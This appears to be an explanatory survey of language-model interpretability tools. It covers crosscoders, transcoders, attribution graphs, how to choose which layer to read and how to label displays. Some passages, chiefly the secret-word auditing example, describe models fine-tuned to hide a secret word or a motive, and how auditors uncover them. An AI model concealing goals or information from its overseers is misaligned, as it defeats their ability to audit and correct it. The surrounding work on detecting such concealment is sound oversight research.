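In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) tracked features through the residual stream of an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer and weakened, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. Many were still substantial across most or all of the model.

A gradual rise across layers could mean that several layers form the feature together, or that one layer forms it and later ones amplify it. The researchers say that telling these two cases apart would require tracing the computation. In either case, the layer where a label first becomes easy to read may not be where the feature began.

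A feature's direction can also change across layers. Most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially even where the feature remained strong. Two dictionaries trained at different layers can therefore represent the same concept with different directions, and software that matches features by direction may miss the match. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs cause some of this drift by passing features on in new directions.

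### Different ideas at different depths

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares one layer with a whole band of layers. The researchers gave Claude lists of unrelated words separated by commas. At each comma, they counted how many of the words so far were among the Jacobian lens's top 25.

Only one or two words were present at the layer at 79% depth. When the researchers counted every word that reached the top 25 at any measured layer from 38% to 92% depth, they found about six. They conclude that the model can hold more concepts at once by storing different ones in different layers. A display of only the 79% layer would have shown at most a third of the words the lens could find.

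Part of the difference may be chance, because a word can reach the top 25 in any of 14 measured layers instead of just one. The count is also a poor measure of separate ideas when the words are related. When the model had read only "shark", its readout contained "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". With a list of 80 words from a single category, the lens showed the category through its members, and nearly all 80 words appeared within the first few items, including those the model had not yet read.

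A model can also carry out the steps of a calculation at different depths. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing out any working. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's list at around 71% depth. The second, 42, reached it about eight percentage points deeper, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that these were also the depths at which the numbers affected the result. A display fixed at one depth would put one of these numbers first and would not show the order in which they appeared.

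### States that a later position reads

Attention lets a token use information from an earlier position even if that information never reaches the top of the network at that position. Attention in layer 31 reads the output of layer 30 at earlier positions. Layers 31 to 53 may then overwrite the information at its original position, so a display of layer 53 would miss it there. A display of only the last token would also miss it, at least until attention brings it to that token.

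Gurnee and colleagues found an example when they told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. They wrote the start of Claude's reply, in which it claimed to have detected one, and its most likely next word was "elephant". That word was already near the top of the lens's list at a comma in the user's message.

To test whether the model was drawing its answer from there, the researchers added the lens's direction for another word, such as "lightning", to the user's message. In most trials, the model then named that word as the implanted thought. It did not mention the word earlier in its reply.

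Some attention heads in the middle band copy the lens's directions from one position to another. Switching off the 1% that did this best reduced the rate at which the model reported an added word from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The model's reports therefore depended on attention carrying information from positions that a display of the reply alone would leave out.

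Two simultaneous tasks can also show up at different tokens. In a version of the sentence-copying test described earlier, Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2. Fruit words appeared at "ook", and the answer to the calculation appeared at the next word, "on". When words for one task were among the lens's top ten at a token, words for the other were also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readouts from separate prompts.

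Searching every position and layer for the state that matters takes a lot of computation. In the family-story experiments of Curth and colleagues, each patched run tests one layer and one token for one changed relationship. A story with five relationships and 60 tokens would take 9,600 runs on a 32-layer model. The researchers used only about 30 stories for each setting.

### Sparse crosscoders

A sparse crosscoder is a dictionary that covers many layers at once. It takes in the activations of all those layers at one token position and produces a single list of features z, from which it reconstructs every layer:

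z = ReLU(Σ_l E_l h_l + b)

estimated h_l = D_l z + b_l

E_l and D_l are the encoder and decoder for layer l, b and b_l are constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

Σ_l ‖h_l − estimated h_l‖² + Σ_l Σ_i z_i ‖D_l,i‖

where D_l,i is the direction of feature i at layer l. The length of that direction measures how strongly the feature appears at the layer. A display can therefore show one label with a curve of its strength over depth.

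Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imaginary model that combines two features into a third over a few layers. An ideal crosscoder would list just those three features, while a separate dictionary for each layer would give 13 in total, most of them repetitions, with arrows showing each feature causing itself one layer later.

On the 18-layer model, a crosscoder did much better on reconstruction and sparsity than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. But it needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss, because it fits each feature to every layer. Restricting each feature to a few neighbouring layers did not avoid this trade-off. These comparisons do not measure what share of the model's behaviour a crosscoder explains.

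*fmxcoders* argues that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. A feature may have strong decoder directions at every layer, but on average only one or two layers effectively determine whether it is active. A curve drawn from the decoder directions would make the feature look more spread out across layers than it is. The paper proposes a redesign, the factorized masked crosscoder.

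This criticism makes those curves weaker evidence that features persist, but it doesn't show that they don't. A feature detected at one layer can help reconstruct the other layers only if the activations there vary with it. The basic crosscoder can't show which layer a feature appeared in first, because it takes all the layers as input together and can use layer 15 to reconstruct layer 3.

### Cross-layer transcoders

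A cross-layer transcoder keeps the order of the layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

z_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

estimated MLP output at layer l = Σ_(k ≤ l) D_(k→l) z_k

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, D_(k→l) holds what the features of layer k write to layer l, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. One feature can write to ten MLPs in a row that would otherwise each need their own "Copenhagen" feature.

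Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the results for the largest dictionaries:

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

To test how much of the 18-layer model's behaviour the features capture, researchers replaced all its MLPs with the reconstructions and left attention in place. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. On the rest, the dictionary had lost something that changed the answer. The test was fairly demanding, since it used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors can also build up, because each layer of the resulting model works from the imperfect output of the layers before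 it.

Results for images are similar. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that cross-layer transcoders matched or slightly beat single-layer ones when both replaced MLP outputs only at the token the model reads its answer from. Both kinds stayed close to the original model when they replaced late layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer at every token. In that test, cross-layer transcoders gained little accuracy, and their main advantage was showing which layers contributed to which.

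The number of decoder directions grows quickly with depth. A feature has nine on average in a 17-layer dictionary, compared with one in a single-layer transcoder. For an 80-layer model the average would be about 40. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation up front and say that single-layer transcoders, or even neurons, can still give useful results. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library meant to make training at scale easier.

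### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph uses these features to show how a model produced one token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Each arrow has a strength:

strength = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

An arrow's weight measures how much the source's output raises the target through the residual stream and attention. The method fixes the attention patterns and normalization at their values for the prompt, so the weights of a feature's incoming arrows sum to its activation before the threshold. With the error nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly.

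In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing each initial in the right place, and from there to features for writing "DAG". The "Analytics" features work mostly through intermediate features at layer 13 and beyond. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for one word, the features for its initial became weaker, as expected from the graph. A display of one layer could show the features for "Analytics" or the features for writing "DAG", but not the connection between them.

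Nothing in the graph explains an error node, so a path traced back from the output stops there. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer ones. The completeness score is more lenient because it counts each explained input, even on paths that can't be traced all the way to the prompt. By that measure the two were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. The cross-layer transcoder's clearest advantage was therefore in tracing complete paths.

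A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the software removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on another acronym prompt, counting whatever they removed as unexplained:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

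Pruning does the most damage when influence is spread evenly, as in the six-layer example. A rule that keeps the fewest nodes needed to cover 80% of the influence would keep five of the six equal layers and drop one arbitrarily. If a thousand features each contributed a little, the rule could remove about 200 of them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses this type of rule and typically reduces 600 to 5,000 features to between 200 and 700. That is still a lot of features to read, so people usually merge similar ones into groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

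The graph describes a substitute for the model, and the substitute could reach the same output in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by deleting features in the original model. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with how much deleting the first feature changed the second. When they made the same changes in the model and its substitute, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones, but both are best treated as hypotheses to test.

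### When two steps become one

Cross-layer transcoders are easy to read because one feature can write to several layers, but this can also make them misrepresent the model's computation. Suppose layer 1 writes "Copenhagen" and layer 2 uses it to compute "Denmark". A transcoder could represent this with two features, one for each step. It could also use a single feature at layer 1 that writes "Copenhagen" to layer 1 and "Denmark" directly to layer 2, which would leave out layer 2's use of "Copenhagen".

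Training tends to favour the single feature if the two steps nearly always occur together. The sparsity penalty for each active feature is proportional to

tanh(c × length of its decoder directions taken together × activation)

where c is a constant. If the product inside the brackets is 2 for each of the two separate features, they cost 0.96 each, or 1.93 in total. A single feature that writes both vectors has a combined length √2 times as large, so it costs tanh(2.83), or 0.99. Merging the steps cuts the penalty almost in half without making the reconstruction worse.

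Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how their own cross-layer method could mislead. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path of only "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features at layer 1. Much of this was useful simplification. But in the single-layer version, the "Copenhagen" features also activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two kinds then reinforced each other, an interaction missing from the cross-layer graph. The researchers say that if the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. Lindsey and colleagues had warned in 2024 that cross-layer dictionaries would probably describe causes differently from the underlying model.

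The defence of cross-layer transcoders is that single-layer transcoders have problems too. If one feature is missing from a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, a reader can't trace the path further back. Shorter paths are also easier to understand, and on a prompt about capital cities the average path was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with single-layer ones.

A researcher could check for a merged step by cancelling "Copenhagen" in the original model between layers 1 and 2. If layer 2 derives "Denmark" from "Copenhagen", "Denmark" should disappear. The merged feature implies that "Denmark" should remain, because what the feature writes to layer 2 depends only on its activation at layer 1.

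Users of open models can also compare the two kinds of graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for making attribution graphs and a way to explore them on Neuronpedia. It described the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, the library first used single-layer transcoders and later added cross-layer ones. They also report that EleutherAI, a research group, independently released another library.

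Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what attention moved between positions but not why. In the acronym example, "National" seems to have almost no influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by directing attention to other words, which the graph cannot show. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this by explaining attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features and adding that information to the graphs.

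## How researchers and interface designers choose layers

A tool that reads a single layer of a language model usually has that layer preset, often without a stated reason. Some researchers test several layers before choosing one, and some designers show many layers at once so that nobody has to choose in advance.

### Default layers

Many tools read the middle layer. In a May 2026 newsletter, Neuronpedia announced sparse autoencoder features for eight open models and called them all "middle layer" sets, without explaining the choice of layer.

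*Activation Oracles* (2025) uses activations from 50% depth as its baseline because an earlier study by Pan and colleagues found that depth to be the best. An activation oracle is an activation-to-text model that answers questions about an activation, such as which word a model is keeping secret. On tasks in which a model hides something, oracles did better with activations from 50% depth than from 75%. On simpler classification questions, anything from 25% to 75% worked well, but results were much worse at 0% and 10%.

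The other common default is two-thirds depth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it for the main natural language autoencoders they trained on three Claude models. They don't explain the choice in the main text of their paper, but they report there that an earlier layer revealed more when they audited a model with a hidden motive.

Neuronpedia's public demonstration offers layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B and layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, also without giving a reason. Llama has 80 layers, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives Gemma's total as 62. Each layer number is therefore two-thirds of the model's total, rounded down, which puts both at 66% depth. Parameter counts offer a rough check, because the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds activations keeps only the layers up to the one it targets. *NLA Models*, the developer kitft's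 list of released models, gives that half for Llama as 47 billion parameters out of 71 billion, or 66%.

Other releases use similar depths. In *nanoNLA*, the developer ceselder reads layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reads layer 42 of a larger Qwen model, and kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* reads layer 20 of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Layer | Depth | Tool |
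|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 36 | 50% | Sparse autoencoder |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 67% | Natural language autoencoder |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42 of 64 | 66% | Natural language autoencoder |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 of 62 | 66% | Natural language autoencoder |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 of 80 | 66% | Natural language autoencoder |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% | Natural language autoencoder |

Some evidence supports a depth near two-thirds. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspected that most features lie between 55% and 80% depth, so they compared oracles trained on different layers of Qwen3-8B. Performance peaked at layer 22, a little over 60% of the way through the model. They recommend about 65% but note that the best depth may differ between models and applications.

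The original training recipe scored 0.244 on the researchers' benchmark, and layer 22 beat layer 18 by only 0.025. Replacing one of the original training datasets with better questions and answers raised the score by 0.066. So for this kind of tool, a designer with limited time may gain more from improving the decoder than from moving it a few layers.

### Layer sweeps and lucky layers

In a layer sweep, a researcher runs the display at every layer on examples with known answers and picks the layer that scores best. The score has to match the display's purpose. If it measured next-token prediction, for example, the last layers would score best even if the display was meant to reveal intermediate concepts.

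A sweep also gives chance many opportunities. Suppose that noise alone puts the expected word in a display's top ten at 1% of layers, independently at each layer. The probability that a search through n layers finds at least one false hit is

P(at least one false hit) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 30% for a 36-layer model and 55% for an 80-layer model. Searching 36 layers at ten token positions raises it to 97%.

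Neighbouring layers are not independent, because they share most of the residual stream. If 36 layers behaved like six blocks of six, with the same result throughout each block, the probability would be about 6%. Whatever the dependence between layers, the probability must lie between 1% and 36%. The 30% figure is therefore close to the worst case, but a designer who hasn't measured the dependence can't assume that the true figure is much lower.

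Searching across layers for the best result also inflates accuracy scores. If a display is right half the time at every layer of a 36-layer model, and a researcher tests each layer on 100 prompts, the scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If errors are independent across layers, the highest-scoring layer will score about 60% on average, although it is no more accurate than the others.

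Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. In this example, the winning layer's score would fall back to about 50% on the new prompts. The second set should differ from the first in the ways that prompts in actual use will. If the display has to find unknown secret words, the second set needs new secret words, not just rephrased prompts.

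This remedy isn't enough for a display that highlights the best layer separately for each prompt, because it searches the layers again for every new prompt. The designer can run the whole search on control prompts that lack the content and report how often the search finds it anyway.

Szablewski and colleagues, who compared ways of implanting behaviours in small models, report each model's score at the best of two or three layers. Their error bars don't include the bias from choosing the highest-scoring layer, which is modest with so few layers. If three layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would exceed the true score by about 0.85 standard errors on average. Choosing the best of 80 layers this way would be much more misleading.

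### Checking the winner by patching

A layer's good score in a sweep shows only that the decoder can read something there, so a researcher still has to use activation patching to check whether the model itself uses it at that layer.

Patching is less suitable for choosing the layer. If a researcher copies the last layer's vector at the last token from one run into another, the model always gives the first run's next-token prediction, because only the normalization and the unembedding remain. A search for the strongest effect at that position would always favour the last layer. At an earlier token, the effect usually disappears in later layers. For the Colosseum prompt, changing the vector at "um" can't affect the answer once later positions have collected all the information from it that the answer depends on. Patching can identify a range of layers in which the information matters at a given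 position, and the sweep can show where in that range it is easiest to read.

A researcher can also choose a layer based on an earlier finding, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they used a layer where others had located a feature for reward-model bias. This avoids having to search for a layer, but it only works if someone has already studied the same concept in the same model.

### Using a band of layers

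A display can also combine several neighbouring layers. Averaging their scores reduces noise that differs from layer to layer, but it also favours content that persists across layers. A word with a probability of 50% at one of five layers and zero at the rest averages 10%, so it would rank below a word with 12% at all five. Taking the maximum would rank the first word higher, but would also be more likely to show a word that scored high by chance. Averaging activations is riskier than averaging scores, because the activations' coordinates change with depth.

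Bauer and colleagues fed layers 21 to 25 to their oracle together, keeping the layers separate. They report a gain of 0.05, compared with 0.025 for layer 22 alone. The five-layer gain was largest on tasks that compare two versions of a model. The researchers argue that most of the benefit comes from choosing a single layer at about 65% depth, which also makes training faster, but by their own figures the single layer provides at most half of the gain.

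The describer that Bazzani and Mossing built reads 28 layers, but its partner model rebuilds only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no benefit in their tests. Training therefore rewards the describer for early-layer content only if that content helps predict layer 24, so even a tool that reads many layers can be biased toward one.

### Choosing a layer to find a secret word

Suppose an auditor wants to find the secret word that a version of Qwen3.6-27B hints at but never says. Torrielli and colleagues did most of the layer selection needed for this.

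The researchers began with examples whose answers they knew. They trained twenty copies of the model, each to hide a different word, and gave each copy 100 prompts such as "Hint me". For each prompt, they queried an oracle for the hidden word in three ways, for a total of 6,000 trials. A trial counted as correct only if the oracle's answer was the hidden word, so nobody had to judge whether a vague description was close enough.

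Researchers and designers also have to choose which token positions to use, and the choice can affect results. Torrielli and colleagues used the last ten tokens of each prompt. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle's average score rose from 1.26 out of 5 with only the final token to 2.10 with the last 50.

Torrielli and colleagues then tested every layer, but chose only among the three depths at which they had trained the oracle. The oracle was right in 6% of trials at layer 32, the middle of the network, and in 41% at layer 48. Random guessing among the twenty words would be right 5% of the time, so an auditor who used the default middle layer would have learned almost nothing.

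They used the same task for two Gemma models and kept the depth from earlier work for Qwen3-8B:

| Model | Layer used | Depth | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 42 | 24% | Best of three trained depths |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 of 36 | 50% | Kept from earlier work |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 of 62 | 74% | Best of three trained depths |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 64 | 75% | Best of three trained depths |

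For the same question, the best of the three depths was the shallowest for one model and the deepest for two others. Each model also had its own oracle, which may explain part of this variation. Either way, a designer can't safely reuse a percentage depth on another model without testing it.

The 35-point gap between layers 32 and 48 is unlikely to be luck. The 6,000 trials contain only twenty different words, so a cautious estimate treats them as twenty observations. The standard error of the difference is then

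√(0.41 × 0.59 / 20 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 20) ≈ 0.12

The gap is nearly three times as large. To get an unbiased accuracy figure for the display, the auditor should use ten of the words to choose the layer and the other ten to measure its accuracy.

The next check is patching, in which the auditor takes the layer-48 activations from a copy that hides "blue" and puts them into a copy that hides "moon". This is possible because all the copies share the same underlying weights. If the hints change from the night sky to the sea, the later layers use information in those activations. If the hints don't change, layer 48 may still be a good place to read the secret, but the display shouldn't present it as the cause of the hints.

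The auditor should also run the oracle on the original model, which has no secret. If the oracle answers "blue" there too, it is biased toward that answer. Repeated sampling also helps. On a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. The oracle's stated confidence can't replace these checks, because Torrielli and colleagues found no useful signal in it. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one.

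After these checks, the auditor can read the unknown model at layer 48. A different question, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested, would need its own layer sweep.

### Showing many layers at once

PatchLens, the browser tool that Lincroft and colleagues presented in November 2026, shows every layer instead of a single one. Its logit lens grid has a row for each token position and a column for each layer. Clicking a cell lists its ten highest-ranked words. It also highlights the cell's row and column, and the earlier positions and layers that could have influenced it, and dims the rest of the grid.

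A window has room for 8 to 12 layers. All of GPT-2 small fits, but Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so users can collapse groups of layers or set a step between columns. With a step of 12, 11 columns span the larger model, spaced about 9.5 percentage points of depth apart. In the arithmetic example from the previous section, Claude's two intermediate results reached the top of the readout only about eight points apart. A grid this coarse could miss one of them, so users who set a step are still choosing layers.

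PatchLens uses the raw logit lens so that it works on every model the server offers. This makes the leftmost columns the least reliable, yet they take up as much of the screen as the others.

The tool's second function is patching. In the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example, the user drags the layer-20 cell at "Tower" onto the layer-20 cell at "um". A third grid then appears, showing the changed cells in a different colour and "Paris" as the final answer. Each drag tests only one cell, so testing every layer of the 80-layer model at all ten positions would take 800 runs for this pair of prompts alone. If a patch has no effect, a beginner can't easily tell whether the layer was irrelevant, the prompts were unsuitable or the tool was broken.

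Designers of guided lessons can specify which layer and position a learner should look at, and Lincroft and colleagues check every built-in prompt in advance to make sure it gives a readable result. This is sensible teaching, but a learner who has seen only these examples may expect intermediate layers to be readable more often than they are.

### What the PatchLens studies tested

Lincroft and colleagues began with a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, who used a programming notebook to apply the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B. Ten had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and participants struggled to relate the plot to the residual stream. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One gave the model the prompt "actor: actress, pilot:" and noticed that "steward" ranked highly at several intermediate layers before the model predicted "co", presumably the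 start of "copilot". But that student could not tell whether they had learned anything about the model in general, and another made more graphs than they could read.

The first full version of PatchLens went to ten more students. Nine completed a standard usability questionnaire and gave PatchLens an average score of 51.9 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68. Two found the screen crowded. The researchers kept the grid dense anyway because the density makes the progression across layers visible.

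The main study randomly assigned 61 people without an AI background to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, a popular tool that teaches the parts of a transformer. PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers out of 13, and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. The result is inconclusive, but a substantial advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

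PatchLens led people to experiment more. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. PatchLens users also reported slightly lower mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 against 8. They more often had trouble with the controls, while Transformer Explainer users more often had trouble with the terminology.

These results provide little evidence about whether a grid is better than a view of one layer. The questions covered subjects such as next-token prediction and the limits of a model's context, and none of the learning objectives concerned what different layers show. The two tools also differed in many other ways. In a direct test, people would use the same tool with either a grid or a single column, then say at what depth an answer appeared and how sure they could be that the model used it there.

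### Following one word through every layer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an interactive version of the viewer that Anthropic's researchers used for the Jacobian lens. The viewer combines a similar grid with line charts. Users can pin words, and a heatmap shows each pinned word's rank at every position and layer. The line charts show its rank across the layers at one position or across the positions at one layer.

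In the paper's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is asked to count to five and "introspect deeply". Claude only counts, but the curves show words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" near the top of the readout until the last few layers, where the next token replaces them. "Halfway" and "done" also appear as the count proceeds.

A rank curve can show a word that stays in second place throughout the network, which a grid of top words would hide. It also makes it easy to tell a word that appears briefly at one layer from one that persists across many. However, the user must now choose words instead of a layer. A user who looks through the readouts and pins the most striking words has searched the whole vocabulary as well as every layer and position. Pinning the words before looking at the readouts would help, as would adding a few unrelated words of similar frequency for comparison.

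### Captions based on beliefs about depth

Some interfaces add a caption to help readers interpret many layers. The caption can be wrong even if the display is right, because its writer may describe what layers are supposed to do instead of what they did on the given prompt.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application that explains a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to non-experts. One page shows a graph of features by layer, similar to the attribution graphs described earlier. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes a caption for the graph. The software then splits the caption into separate claims. It checks numbers and feature labels against the data, but uses the same Qwen model to judge whether more general claims are plausible.

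The paper shows this check for the prompt "The capital of France is". According to the caption, the early layers encode the basic elements of the text. The checker marked this claim as verified, citing the "well-established general principle" that early layers handle syntax, grammar and basic patterns. But two of the features for this prompt appear in the opposite order. In the 32-layer model, "country capitals", a concept central to the prompt, appears at layer 4, and the grammatical feature "article structures" appears at layer 21.

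The checker also approved the caption's claims about the later layers. It accepted the grammatical features at layer 21 as a sign of developing "thematic connections and abstract meaning" because middle layers are expected to develop these. For the last layers, the caption's claim about synthesis matched a general statement that someone had put into the data the checker consulted, "This layer family synthesizes accumulated abstractions", which was followed by similar statements. The checker also accepted that high feature activations suggest the model is confident, although the activations it cited don't measure confidence.

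Eidt and Feldhus report that 45 of 46 claims in these overview captions passed the check, which shows that the captions usually named real features at the right layers. But a claim about depth that matches the general principle can pass whatever the features are, so the result doesn't show that the captions' description of depth came from the prompt. A simple control would be to shuffle the features' layer numbers, then write and check the caption again. If the same description still passes, the check isn't testing whether it came from the prompt.

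In ELIA's user study, eighteen computer science students answered multiple-choice questions about its pages, and even the novices averaged 95%. The students understood what they read, but this doesn't show that the captions are true, because people can understand false captions too. A safer caption would state that "country capitals" was active at layer 4 and "article structures" at layer 21, without claiming what early or middle layers are for.

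### Labelling the read point

Existing labels often give part of the information a reader needs. The Qwen2.5-7B release by kitft specifies the "residual stream output of block 20", which identifies both the layer and the place within it. A Neuronpedia feature page for Gemma 3 27B lists "resid_post_all/layer_41_width_262k", which gives the place, layer and feature dictionary size to readers who know the abbreviations. Neither label gives the model's total number of layers or the reason for choosing that layer.

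Layer numbering often causes confusion. Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B both have 64 layers, but Neuronpedia's list of middle-layer features uses layer 32 for the first and layer 31 for the second. The developers may have chosen different layers, or one of them may have numbered the layers from zero.

A complete label should state:

- the exact model, the layer, the total number of layers and whether the count starts at zero or one
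- the place within the layer and the token position or positions
- the decoder, and the layers used to train it if it needed training
- how the designer chose the layer, with its score on examples that played no part in the choice

For the secret-word display, this could be: "Qwen3.6-27B, residual stream after layer 48 of 64 (75% depth), last ten tokens of the prompt. An activation oracle trained on activations from 25%, 50% and 75% depth generated this answer. We chose the layer because it gave the most correct answers for 20 known secret words." The designer would add the accuracy on new words, or state that nobody has measured it.

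The label should be next to the readout. Lincroft and colleagues argue that people won't connect a caveat to a result if it appears somewhere else, and they concede that PatchLens only partly solves this problem. Its users rated their understanding above their measured accuracy on six of the nine learning objectives, compared with one of nine for Transformer Explainer. The study didn't test labels, so it is unclear how much a better label would reduce this overconfidence.
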